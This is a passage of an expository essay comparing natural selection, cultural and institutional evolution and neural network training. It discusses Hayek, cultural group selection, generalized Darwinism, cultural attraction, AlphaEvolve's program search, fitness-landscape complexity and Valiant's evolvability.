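The economist Friedrich Hayek applied the argument to law, property and morals, most fully in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–1979) and *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). He claimed that rules such as respecting property and keeping contracts spread because the groups that followed them prospered. Those groups had more surviving children, attracted outsiders or displaced their neighbours. Their members did not need to understand why the rules worked, and often gave reasons for them that were unrelated to prosperity.

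The standard objection, which the economist Viktor Vanberg pressed in 1986, is that a rule may benefit a group while each member would do better to break it while others follow it. Suppose two villages of equal size depend on irrigation ditches, and custom requires every family to help clean them. In village A, 80% of families help, and in village B, 20% do. Better harvests allow A to grow by 30%, while B shrinks by 30%. Within each village, however, families that shirk do better than those that help, so the share of helpers falls to 74% in A and 16% in B.

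If we treat each village as a unit in the Price equation, the selection term, which measures the effect of A's growth at B's expense, is +9 percentage points. The term for change within the villages is −5.3 points, so the overall share of helpers rises from 50% to 53.7%. If the losses within the villages were twice as large, the share would fall to 48.4%, even though A, the more cooperative village, still grew and B still shrank. Hayek described the growth of successful groups but did not adequately explain why shirking within them would not cancel the effect of that growth.

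The theory of cultural group selection, which Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich did much to develop, describes several ways that groups can stay different and cooperation can survive within them. People tend to copy what most of those around them do, so newcomers adopt local customs and villages remain different. For some rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, following the majority is already in everyone's interest. Groups can also punish offenders. If the villagers fine every family that shirks, a family may do better by helping than by shirking and paying the fine, so helpers may no longer be at a disadvantage within their own village.

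Punishment can keep almost any rule in place, though, including harmful ones. According to the theory, groups therefore settle into different stable customs, some better for the group than others. The better customs then spread as successful groups grow, outsiders imitate them and people migrate to places where life is better. Hayek's conclusion can then hold, but only if groups differ enough and people copy or join other groups partly because of the customs that made those groups successful.

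Groups seem to differ more in culture than in genes. *Culture Rather Than Genes Provides Greater Scope for the Evolution of Large-Scale Human Prosociality* (Bell, Richerson and McElreath, 2009) compared pairs of neighbouring countries. On average, differences between the two countries accounted for about 8% of the variation in people's answers to questions about values and beliefs, compared with about 0.5% of genetic variation. Selection between groups therefore has more variation to act on if the traits are cultural. However, the answers came from modern nations, many of which have national schools and media that make their citizens more alike, so the figures may not apply to the small societies of the past.

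Turchin, a leading advocate of the theory, acknowledges that a substantial proportion of evolutionary scientists doubt that group selection of any kind is an important force.

### Clans in New Guinea

The best-known measurement of how fast such selection could work is Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* They collected anthropologists' records of warfare and the disappearance of groups in New Guinea, where many communities had lived without a state until recently. According to Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, 18% of the clans among the Mae Enga, a highland people, disappeared in each 25-year generation. Rates across the island ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. Zhang and Mace (2021), in *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, cite the same research for a rate of 10%, so it is uncertain which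 figure best summarizes the findings.

Soltis and his colleagues concluded that a single beneficial custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way. A simple calculation shows why it would take so long. Suppose that groups with the custom never disappear, that groups without it disappear at a fixed rate, and that the survivors split to fill the gaps. If a fraction e of the groups without the custom disappears in each generation, the ratio of groups with it to groups without it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e). The time the custom takes to spread from 10% to 90% of groups is then:

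| Groups without the custom that disappear per 25 years | Time to spread |
|---|---|
| 1.6% | about 6,800 years |
| 10% | about 1,040 years |
| 16.7% | about 600 years |
| 31.3% | about 290 years |

These times are a best case, in which the custom always saves a group. If many clans disappeared through bad luck or because they had few fighters, the custom would spread more slowly. Selection by the disappearance of groups might therefore explain changes over many centuries, but not the spread of factory work or votes for women within a few generations. Imitation can work much faster, because one group can copy another's custom without any group having to collapse.

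A clan can also disappear while most of its members survive. Members of a defeated clan typically scattered and joined relatives elsewhere. Zhang and Mace emphasise that cultures too can become extinct without deaths, because people may give up their old practices. The refugees may have adopted their hosts' customs, as the theory requires, or brought their own, and we cannot tell which from the rate at which clans disappeared.

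Turchin also points out that most of the fighting took place between clans that shared a language, and that larger cultural groups rarely disappeared, as the island's more than 1,000 languages suggest. If neighbouring clans had much the same institutions, even frequent extinction of clans would have changed those institutions little. He attributes the small scale of war to mountains and dense forest, and argues that this small scale explains why intense warfare in New Guinea did not lead to large states. The explanation is plausible, but it lets him keep his wider theory despite an apparent counterexample, so it needs support from other regions.

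### Databases of past societies

Turchin and his colleagues have looked for that support in historical data. In *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013), they simulated competition between states across Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. In the simulation, the institutions that held large societies together spread through war and took resources to maintain. Warfare intensified as horse-based military technology spread from the Eurasian steppe. The model reproduced about 65% of the variation in where large states had existed.

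Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) then statistically compared rival explanations, using data on the largest societies of Africa and Eurasia over 3,000 years. Large societies were more common near the steppe and where people had farmed for longer, but no more common where natural conditions were especially good for farming. The study used distance from the steppe as a proxy for warfare, but places near the steppe also shared trade, migration and disease, so the result does not isolate the effect of war.

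A broader test used Seshat, a databank that records features such as population, levels of government and weapons for hundreds of past societies. In *Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues tested many combinations of 17 possible causes of social complexity. The best model included agricultural productivity and military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. The analysis tested whether conditions in one century help predict complexity in later ones, so it is better evidence than a map showing cavalry and empires in the same places.

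Such databases have had serious quality problems. In 2019, Whitehouse, Francois and colleagues reported in *Nature* that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become large. This challenged a prominent application of cultural group selection, which holds that such beliefs helped large societies to form. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of Missing Data Determined Conclusions Regarding Moralizing Gods*, found that the analysis had counted missing information as evidence that the belief was absent. More than half of the entries lacked this information, mostly those for early societies with little writing. Without this assumption, the conclusion no longer held, and Whitehouse and his colleagues retracted the paper. They later reported a similar order of events from revised data. Historians also objected to individual entries and to specialists'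 limited role in checking them.

Even perfect records would leave the mechanism unclear. If states near the steppe developed larger armies and more officials, the reason could be that weaker states perished, that rulers copied their enemies, or that ministers designed reforms to meet a threat. In a review, Turchin and Sergey Gavrilets (2021) count competition, warfare, cultural exchange and selective imitation as parts of the same theory of selection at several levels. Because the theory is so broad, a link between war and large states supports it without showing which of the four processes was responsible.

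### Is this Darwinian evolution?

Economists who use evolutionary ideas disagree about what they are claiming. Stoelhorst (2008), in *Darwinian Foundations for Evolutionary Economics*, distinguishes three positions. Nelson treats variation, selection and retention as a useful way to organise research. Hodgson and his allies hold that the same general principles govern biological and social evolution. Ulrich Witt and Christian Cordes defend the continuity hypothesis. They argue that human culture began from abilities and dispositions that natural selection produced, but has since changed by different processes.

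*In Defence of Generalized Darwinism* (Aldrich, Hodgson and colleagues, 2008) argues that Darwin's principles apply to every complex population system, meaning a population of varied entities that compete for scarce resources, can perish, and can keep and pass on solutions to their problems. The paper presents this as a generalisation, not an analogy, just as the laws of motion apply to both planets and billiard balls even though the two differ in detail. Species qualify as complex population systems, and so do firms and other institutions that hold together and retain what they have learned.

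Witt objects that new ideas spreading from person to person, rather than selection, drive cultural change. Aldrich and colleagues answer that this is a claim about the relative size of the two terms in the Price equation. If most change happens within firms as their members learn, the second term is larger, but the equation still holds. On this reading, measurement could settle part of the dispute, and the figures for factories and shops suggest that the answer differs between industries.

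The reply gives generalised Darwinism the same weakness as the Price equation, which is consistent with any division of change between its two terms and doesn't predict which will occur. In *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) count any explanation of why some customs last longer than others as an explanation by selection. A parliament's reasoned repeal of a bad law would then be selection as much as a firm's bankruptcy. They accept that their principles are never sufficient and that every case needs its own detailed mechanism, which then provides most of the explanation.

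Stoelhorst offers a stricter test, adapted from the philosopher Jon Elster. To explain a practice by its function, one must show that it has a certain effect, that the effect is beneficial, and that the benefit helps keep the practice going. If a firm's invoice check prevents fraud but persists only because nobody has thought of dropping it, its usefulness does not explain why the firm still has it.

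Scholz and Reydon (2013), in *On the Explanatory Power of Generalized Darwinism*, raise a more basic difficulty about what counts as a population. Biologists define a population by reproduction. Finches on Daphne Major belong together because they descend from common ancestors and breed with one another, however much their beaks differ. Researchers who study firms usually define a population by shared features, such as making the same product, so a firm that changes too much leaves the population instead of becoming a new variant within it. Studebaker made wagons before it made cars. If the population consists of wagon makers, Studebaker left it by moving into cars, and evolution within that population cannot explain the origin of carmakers.

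Some organisations have something like parents. The economist Steven Klepper found that many leading firms in the early American car industry were founded by people who had worked for earlier carmakers, and that the offshoots of successful firms tended to do better than other newcomers. A new branch of a chain has an even clearer parent. But most institutions do not reproduce in this way. A new constitution may combine one country's court system with another's voting system, and a firm can change its routines completely without producing a new firm.

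One response is to treat people as the population and rules as traits they acquire. Models of cultural evolution can then track how common a custom is among people who learn from one another, as in the irrigation village example. Henrich emphasises that these models do not need units that copy themselves, sharply separate traits or faithful copying. Stoelhorst treats groups of people as the things that survive or fail, and gives institutions a role like that of genes, as rules that shape how a group behaves. On his account, institutions undergo selection only when groups compete.

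These responses make a Darwinian description possible for clans and many firms, but the description then explains how many people follow a rule, not necessarily where the rule came from. Selection can raise or lower the number of followers even if a committee wrote the rule.

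## Does deliberate design break the comparison?

Legislators, managers and engineers usually propose changes that they expect to solve a problem, whereas mutations arise whether or not an organism needs them. The hard seeds on Daphne Major in 1977, for example, did not make mutations for deep beaks any more likely. Like human design, gradient descent is directed. The objection is that people and gradient descent account for most of the improvement by producing good variants, which leaves selection little to explain.

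### Three meanings of "blind"

A process can be blind in the sense that it has no goal, that nobody foresees its final result, or that its new variants are no more likely to succeed than random ones. It can be blind in one sense and not another. For example, someone who tries the keys on a ring in random order has a goal, but can't foresee which key will open the door and does no better than chance.

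| | Natural selection | Training a neural network | Institutional change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | True, unless a breeder is involved | False, since researchers choose the loss | False of most reforms, but often true of what many people's decisions add up to |
| Nobody foresees the final result | True | True of the weights | Partly true: reformers may foresee the early effects of a change but miss the later ones |
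| New variants do no better than random ones | Roughly true of mutations | False, since the gradient directs each step | Varies from case to case |

How much we need selection to explain depends mainly on the last row. We could measure how directed a process is by comparing how often its proposals succeed with how often random ones do. On a smooth slope, very small steps succeed every time if gradient descent chooses them and about half the time if they are random.

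Having a goal does not by itself make variation directed. A government may know exactly what it wants from a reform and still do no better than chance at choosing one that achieves it. People who can plan their own actions may also produce a result that nobody planned as a whole. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that languages and common law developed this way.

In the Price equation, improvements that managers design within their own firms count as transmission, so this objection, like Witt's, is about the size of the transmission term relative to the selection term.

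### Can foresight itself be blind?

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that design depends on blind trials. According to Hodgson and Knudsen's account of his 1987 argument, effective foresight must rest on tested knowledge, because otherwise nobody has grounds to trust it. A genuine innovation goes beyond that knowledge, so its inventors cannot judge how likely it is to succeed. In this sense all genuine innovations are blind, however carefully people think about them.

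It is hard to see what could refute this argument if "genuine" innovation means whatever existing knowledge does not cover. If a new law works as its drafters predicted, a defender can say that they relied on tested knowledge and the law was not a genuine innovation. If it fails, the defender can say that the failure confirms that innovation is blind. Also, even if inventors cannot assess an idea's chances, it does not follow that the idea is no better than a random one. A person's hunches may be right more often than chance even if nobody can say why.

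One could test Campbell's claim by deciding which proposals count as new before anyone knows how they turn out, and then comparing them with random ones. In that form the claim looks too strong. An engineer's first design for an unusual bridge is much more likely to stand than a random arrangement of steel, and the network that learned addition modulo 113 correctly answered pairs that were not in its training data. Knowledge from old cases can improve the odds in new ones without making success certain. Campbell's argument is more convincing as the weaker claim that foresight gets worse as new cases become less like those that produced the knowledge.

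Hodgson and Knudsen reply that intentions also have causes. People's habits and instincts, which have an evolutionary history, shape what they want and how they plan. The breeder who practises artificial selection is a product of evolution too. A Darwinian account can therefore include deliberate choice, but it also has to explain it.

Most critics of the analogy would agree that intentions have causes, but those causes may be too remote to explain a particular design. The American officials who wrote the 2007 rules for the Colorado River chose 1,075 feet as the level of Lake Mead at which water cuts would begin. Evolution helps explain why humans can reason about reservoirs, but not why the officials chose 1,075 feet rather than 1,100. Explaining that choice would require looking at their simulations and negotiations.

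The reply makes a claim that evidence could count against. Hodgson and Knudsen say that habits and instincts help explain why decision-makers sometimes persist with a plan despite signs that it is failing. If people dropped failing plans as soon as the evidence warranted it, there would be no such persistence to explain.

Generalised Darwinism itself is much harder to refute. It may not apply to some institutions, such as one that has no rivals and that nobody copies. But where it does apply, it is compatible with any amount of design, so successful planning cannot count against it.

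### Passing on acquired improvements

Deliberate changes have another advantage over mutations because people can pass on what they have improved. A weightlifter's children do not inherit the muscles that training built, but a manager who improves a routine can teach it to new employees. Neural network training is similar, since each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced.

Social scientists often call such inheritance Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste de Lamarck, who believed that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during life. The label fits networks only loosely, because they have no equivalent of the separation between an animal's genes and the body those genes help to build. A network's weights both carry over from one training step to the next and produce its behaviour.

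Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, distinguish guided variation, a process modelled by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, from selection. In guided variation, people alter what they have learned, through reasoning or trial and error, and pass on the altered version. In content bias, which works like selection, people compare the existing versions and adopt one without altering it. Content bias needs variety to act on, whereas guided variation can work even if everyone starts with the same version.

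Suppose two firms have productivities of 1.0 and 1.4, and the best attainable productivity is 2.0. If each firm closes a fifth of its remaining gap every year, they reach 1.20 and 1.52 after one year and 1.89 and 1.94 after ten. Selection between two unchanging firms could never have raised the average above 1.4. If both had started at 1.0, selection could not have raised the average at all, while guided variation would still have brought both firms to 1.89 in ten years.

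The difference between the two firms also shrinks, from 0.40 to 0.04. This does little harm as long as managers can tell which changes would be improvements, because they can then respond to new conditions without a stock of old variants. But if they all share a mistaken belief, there may be no firm left that does things differently and could outcompete the others.

Guided variation can preserve variety if trial and error leads different people to different solutions. Acerbi and Mesoudi describe a study of prehistoric arrowheads, which came in a few uniform types in Nevada but varied widely in California. The archaeologists Robert Bettinger and Jelmer Eerkens suggested that hunters in Nevada copied the designs of successful or prestigious hunters, while those in California modified their own by trial and error. Later experiments showed that these two ways of learning can produce the same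 patterns.

A process that passes on acquired changes needs some way to favour improvements over damage. Hodgson and Knudsen observe that if organisms inherited every acquired characteristic, babies would be born as wrinkled as their parents. They conclude that Lamarckian inheritance needs natural selection to guide it, because they see no other plausible mechanism. Neural network training is a counterexample, at least outside biology. The gradient favours changes that reduce the loss, although no variants compete. Natural selection did produce the people who invented gradient descent, but it is as remote an explanation here as it was for the level of Lake Mead. A step that helps on one batch can still do damage on other data, and the next step starts from the damaged weights.

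### Cultural attraction

Some cultural patterns may owe little to either selection or design. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber argue in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (2014) that people often reconstruct what they learn instead of copying it. For example, a student who sees a spelling mistake on the board will usually write the word correctly in her notes. If people change an idea in similar ways when they reconstruct it, the idea drifts towards certain forms, which Claidière and colleagues call attractors. A tradition can then remain stable even if nobody copies it accurately.

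Their scheme consists of nested kinds of model. Attraction always fits the evolutionary kind, which derives the frequencies of variants from earlier frequencies, but it fits the selectional kind only in some circumstances.

Their main example is the borrowed Latin word "data", which English speakers may pronounce "dar-ta" or "day-ta". The second pronunciation fits the sound patterns of English better, so learners tend to shift towards it. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, each newcomer hears the word from one randomly chosen speaker and then says it as follows:

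| Pronunciation heard | Newcomer says "dar-ta" | Newcomer says "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| "dar-ta" | 80% | 20% |
| "day-ta" | 2% | 98% |

If 1% of speakers say "day-ta" at first, 21% of the next generation will say it, and 83% will after ten generations. The share settles at about 91%, where as many people switch away from "day-ta" as switch to it. Nobody has to prefer "day-ta" or choose to learn from people who say it. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero on average because both kinds of speaker are equally likely to serve as models, so the whole change comes from the transmission term.

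Claidière and colleagues' original table lists average impacts instead of probabilities. Each use of either pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one. But each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". In their simulation, "day-ta" rises from 0.1% to 86% of uses. If variants barely affected one another's numbers, the same calculation would reduce to the replicator equation. Claidière and colleagues therefore treat selection as a special case of attraction.

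Such tables can also describe institutions. In a two-party system, some people vote for one party because they dislike the other, so each party's popularity brings votes to its rival. If the effect is equally strong in both directions, the two parties tend towards equal shares wherever they start. Institutions and beliefs can also support each other. Claidière and colleagues suggest that shamanism gives hallucinations an accepted meaning, while the hallucinations seem to confirm the shaman's powers.

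### How much does attraction explain?

Acerbi and Mesoudi object that Claidière and colleagues define attraction so broadly that it covers almost any directional change in culture, including selection. They see little need for this broad concept, because existing theories of cultural evolution already cover the same processes. They prefer a narrow concept that includes only changes people make to an idea as they pass it on. They consider this the same as Boyd and Richerson's guided variation.

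The extended concept has much the same weakness as generalised Darwinism, because hardly any directional change could count against it. Claidière and colleagues accept that attractors only describe a pattern. The explanation has to come from what they call factors of attraction, such as the sound system of English, and researchers can test claims about these factors.

Evidence can settle the disagreement over whether attraction or selection matters more in a given case. In a 2002 model by Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, people turn any intermediate belief about the moon into one of two extremes, that it has intentions or that it is just a big rock. If people in the model are even slightly more likely to learn from those who believe the moon is a rock, that belief eventually takes over, even if the pull toward the other belief is much stronger.

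In 2007 Claidière and Sperber replied that this result depends on special assumptions. In the model, selection favours exactly one of the two attractors, and nobody escapes an attractor's pull. If selection favours a mixture of the two beliefs, the population still ends up at one of the extremes. If people sometimes escape an attractor, the outcome depends on the relative strength of selection and attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi find this reply more convincing, but doubt that models alone can settle the question.

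Acerbi and Mesoudi know of only one experiment that directly compared selection with change during retelling. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas had some participants retell stories from memory, so the content could change. Others chose which stories to read and pass on, but could not alter them. Disgusting material did better in both versions. Less disgusting material disappeared completely when people could only choose, but some survived when they could only retell. Acerbi and Mesoudi take this as a sign that selection had the larger effect. However, both processes favoured the same material, so the experiment could not show which would have more influence if they favoured different material.

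The answer also depends on what we count as transmitted. People who retell *Cinderella* usually preserve the plot but reconstruct the sentences. Acerbi and Mesoudi expect people to copy more faithfully when small mistakes ruin the result, as in tying a Windsor knot, or when they have written records. By this reasoning, officials may reproduce the text of a law exactly for centuries, while judges and citizens reconstruct the customs around it.

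Supporters of attraction have since accepted part of this position. Claidière and Sperber (2024), in *Cultural Attractors*, report general agreement that selection and attraction can both contribute to cultural evolution, though their relative importance is still disputed. They also show that attraction does not have to come from psychology. People who build dry stone walls cannot simply copy a pattern, because every stone is different. Gravity and the available stone guide their choices, which helps explain why the technique is stable and widespread.

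### A language model that mutates programs

Some AI systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), combine directed variation with explicit selection. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores programs. AlphaEvolve gives a language model some earlier programs with their scores and prompts it to propose changes. It then runs and scores the new program, stores promising results in a database and repeats the cycle.

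According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve returns only the top-ranked correct programs to the database. It can preserve variety by using islands, which are partly separate populations, or MAP-Elites, a method that groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best one in each group.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best known method for this case, which dated from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. At Google, it also found a better way to schedule work in data centres and sped up training of the language model it runs on.

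The table multiplication search combined several of the processes compared here. The language model redesigned a gradient-based search program, which then found the 48-multiplication method. Google DeepMind (2025) says that the redesign took 15 mutations and changed several parts of the program, including its loss function.

AlphaEvolve's search has a goal, because its users define success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The search is still blind to the final result, since nobody knew in advance which program would succeed. The scoring function can run a program and measure the result without a model of why a change helps.

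The language model's proposals are directed. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes them as "not random character flips" but informed changes that take account of earlier programs and the user's advice. A test of a different system supports the idea that such changes help. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) uses a language model to improve formulas that describe data. Accuracy fell on average when the researchers swapped the model's changes for random replacements of parts of a formula. The test covered only two data sets, with five runs on each.

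AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. Better proposals may explain part of this difference, but AlphaEvolve also gives the language model more information and lets it change much longer programs. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better with better language models. But *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) found that, in evolutionary search with language models more generally, smaller or cheaper models sometimes did better than stronger ones if they tended to make steady, local improvements.

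These results fit the weaker version of Campbell's argument. The language model can draw on existing code and mathematics to make useful suggestions for a new problem, but its judgement is not good enough to replace testing.

Directed proposals can also reduce variety. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, studied how language models change programs when there is no selection. They asked a model to change a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. They counted the different programs and the different "skeletons", the structures left after ignoring details such as whether the program turns left or right.

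In 150 runs using 50 differently worded instructions and three starting programs, the model produced a median of about 10 skeletons, and fewer than 20 in 87% of runs. Randomly replacing parts of the program produced about 143 on average, so the small programming language does not explain the low variety. In one run, the model spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs.

This is attraction without selection, as in the "day-ta" example, because nothing rewarded the programs that kept returning. The effect depended greatly on the instruction. Gurkan and colleagues got an average of 1.7 skeletons when they asked for "a small mutation" and 140 when they asked for "exploratory modifications". In a comparison of seven models, one produced a single skeleton in some runs, while another, which reasoned before answering, produced up to 225. The comparison had only one run for each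 combination of model and instruction.

Gurkan and colleagues used one simple programming language and did not examine what the programs did, so programs with the same skeleton may have behaved differently. Their results still suggest why systems such as AlphaEvolve need ways to preserve variety. Selection might also push programs away from the forms a language model tends to produce, but the researchers leave open how selection and the model's tendencies interact.

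## Does blind fitting find the best solution available?

A search that preserves much variety can still stop well short of the best solution. Even where Fisher's theorem applies, it shows only that selection will favour the best variant already present. Whether the search then finds a better one depends on the fitness landscape, which maps every possible variant to its fitness and places variants that differ by one small change next to each other.

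### Local peaks

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the idea of a fitness landscape in 1932. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) sets out a simple version in which every gene has two alleles. A genome of n genes then has 2ⁿ possible genotypes, each with n neighbours that differ from it in one gene. If helpful mutations spread and harmful ones die out, a population moves from one genotype to a fitter neighbour until it reaches a local peak, where no neighbour is fitter. A higher peak may exist elsewhere, but the population would have to cross a valley of lower fitness to reach it.

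Wright wrote that selection would "easily carry the species to the nearest peak". He saw the problem as how a species could then reach a higher one. He suggested that a species split into many small populations might do so, because chance can carry a small population through a valley.

Two genes are enough to create a fitness valley. Suppose genotype ab has a fitness of 1.0 and AB has 1.5, while Ab and aB have 0.8 and 0.7. A population at ab cannot reach AB one beneficial mutation at a time, because each mutation lowers fitness without the other. Every fitness landscape with more than one peak contains at least one such pair of genes.

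A third gene may offer a way round, however. Kaznatcheev describes a population that acquires an extra mutation, C, and loses it again later. With made-up fitness values, the route could be:

abc (1.0) → abC (1.1) → AbC (1.2) → ABC (1.3) → ABc (1.5)

Institutions have valleys too. A factory with unreliable suppliers needs large stocks of parts. If it reduces its stocks, production stops whenever a delivery is late, and if it pays more for punctual deliveries but keeps its stocks, it gains little for the money. Making both changes together may save money, but a manager who tries one change at a time and keeps only the improvements will not discover this.

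The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed the NK model to study how such interactions shape a landscape. N is the number of genes, and K is the number of other genes that affect each gene's contribution to fitness. If K is zero, there is one peak, and every uphill path reaches it within N steps. If K is N − 1, its maximum, a mutation in one gene changes the contribution of every gene, so neighbouring genotypes have unrelated fitness values. Each genotype then has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being fitter than all N of its neighbours. With ten genes, there are on average 93 local peaks among 1,024 genotypes, and a population that only climbs will probably stop at one of the lower ones.

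Nobody knows how rugged natural landscapes are, because experimenters have measured only tiny parts of them. Kaznatcheev cites a survey of 12 studies, half of which covered four or five positions in the genome. One landscape, of four mutations in a malaria parasite gene that affects drug resistance, had two peaks.

### Why large networks rarely get stuck

Gradient descent goes down a loss landscape instead of up a fitness landscape, so the equivalent trap is a local minimum. Researchers long suspected that such traps would make large networks hard to train. As late as 2012, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio treated them as a major obstacle in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*.

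Having many weights makes a network less likely to get stuck at a poor solution during training. A point where the slope is zero is a local minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. If it curves downwards in even one, the point is a saddle, like a mountain pass, and training can continue from it. If each direction were equally likely to curve either way, independently of the others, a zero-slope point in a network with 100 weights would have less than one chance in 10³⁰ of being a minimum.

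The directions in a real network's loss landscape are not independent, and most of them curve upwards once the loss is low. In 2014, Yann Dauphin, Bengio and their colleagues examined small networks and found that flat points had many downward directions when the loss was high and few when it was low. This suggests that most minima where training could get stuck are fairly good. Kucharavy and colleagues also cite research on networks with more weights than they need to fit their data, in which the extra weights appear to smooth the landscape and connect its minima.

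A large number of dimensions does not by itself keep a search from getting stuck. In the most rugged NK landscapes, a climb with 1,000 genes typically ends within about a dozen steps, because the fitness of one genotype gives no information about the fitness of its neighbours. Large networks benefit from the smoothness of their loss landscapes as well as from their size. Even so, training is not guaranteed to reach the lowest possible loss. Researchers are usually satisfied with weights that perform well, and they rarely know how much better the best ones would be.

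### Climbs that take too long

Wright assumed that a population would soon reach the nearest peak. Kaznatcheev questioned this using computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

Uphill paths can be extremely long. Suppose the eight genotypes of three genes, from least to most fit, are 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101 and 100. Each differs from the one before in a single gene, so a population could climb through all eight one mutation at a time. The same pattern with 20 genes allows a climb of more than a million steps. But a single mutation also leads from the lowest genotype, 000, to the highest, 100, so a population that happened to take the biggest available improvement would reach the top in one step.

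Kaznatcheev proved that on some other NK landscapes, even with K = 2, every uphill path from certain starting points takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of genes and c is a positive constant. If c were 0.1, the minimum would be about 1,000 steps with 100 genes and about 10³⁰ with 1,000.

The proof starts from a kind of logical puzzle that computer scientists already knew had this property. Kaznatcheev translated each puzzle into an NK landscape so that every improving step in one matched an improving step in the other.

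He also proved that a single peak doesn't guarantee a quick climb. On some landscapes with one peak and no valleys, every genotype has a path to the top of at most n steps, but a population that takes a random improvement each time will almost certainly follow a path whose length grows faster than any fixed power of n.

The theorem about 2^(cn) steps covers populations that change one gene at a time and never move to lower fitness. A broader result, which also covers sex, large mutations and random drift, is that no process with feasible resources can find a peak on every NK landscape with K = 2. This result assumes that a certain class of search problems is hard, which is widely believed but unproven.

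These results all concern worst cases, so they show that hard landscapes exist but not that real organisms live on them. They also assume that the landscape stays the same and that a genotype's fitness does not depend on which others are common. Kaznatcheev accepts that organisms change their own environment over long periods, so a fixed landscape is a fair approximation only for a limited time. This makes a fitness peak even harder to reach, since the landscape may change before a population finishes a long climb.

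The best evidence of slow climbing comes from bacteria whose fitness is still rising slightly after more than 50,000 generations in constant conditions. Kaznatcheev argued in *Genetics* in 2019 that hard landscapes would produce the gradual weakening of selection seen in such experiments, according to the University of Oxford's summary, *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*. However, he had acknowledged in 2013 that the bacteria might instead be crossing small valleys from one easily reached peak to the next.

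Later work has shown that a landscape can be hard to climb even when its structure is simple. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) built such a landscape from a chain of eight-variable groups, each linked only to the groups next to it. From a particular starting point, every uphill path is exponentially long. When interactions are this sparse, algorithms that use the whole network of interactions can find the highest peak in a feasible time. An engineer who knew how all the parts interacted could therefore calculate the best combination, while a population making one improvement at a time from that starting point would not reach even a local peak in a feasible time.

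Other landscapes are easy to climb. If the interactions among n genes form a tree, with no loops, no uphill path is longer than n(n + 1)/2 steps, or 5,050 for 100 genes. Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, studied a wider class, in which the genes have an order and the best state of each depends only on those before it. Taking random improvements leads to the peak quickly on all these landscapes, but always taking the largest improvement can take exponentially many steps. A small difference in how a process chooses among improvements can therefore matter as much as the landscape.

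A population that never reaches a peak always has room to improve. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) proposes that hard landscapes could make evolution open-ended in this way. Kaznatcheev therefore prefers to describe organisms as "adapting to" their environment rather than "adapted for" it.

### What can evolve with feasible resources

In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) asks which abilities evolution can acquire reliably. He treats an organism as a rule for responding to conditions, such as one that switches on an enzyme when certain substances are present. An ideal rule gives the best response in every case. An organism scores +1 for each response that agrees with the ideal and −1 for each that does not, and its performance is the average of these scores.

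A class of ideal rules is evolvable if mutation and selection can come arbitrarily close to any rule in the class, from any starting point and with high probability. The population size, the number of generations and the number of experiences must grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of conditions and of the precision required. Selection can use only each variant's overall performance, not which cases it got wrong.

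Suppose the ideal is to make the enzyme only when substances 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and each substance is present half the time, independently of the others. A mutation can add a substance to the organism's rule, remove one or swap one for another. One possible route is:

| The organism makes the enzyme | Agreement with the ideal | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 12.5% | −0.75 |
| If substance 4 is present | 50% | 0 |
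| If 1 is present | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| If 1 and 2 are present | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| If 1, 2 and 3 are present | 100% | 1 |

The first mutation helps even though substance 4 is irrelevant, because it makes the organism produce the enzyme less often. Valiant proved that all rules requiring every substance in some set are evolvable if all combinations of substances are equally common.

Parity rules are not evolvable under the same conditions. Under a parity rule, the ideal organism makes the enzyme when an odd number of the substances in a particular set are present. An organism that uses the wrong set agrees with the ideal exactly half the time, whether its set is wrong by one substance or by twenty, so selection can't favor sets that are closer to the right one. With 30 substances, there are over a billion possible sets, and Valiant's proof shows that no other way of encoding the rules avoids the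 problem. A learner that can examine individual examples can find the right set efficiently, so evolution in this model is strictly weaker than learning.

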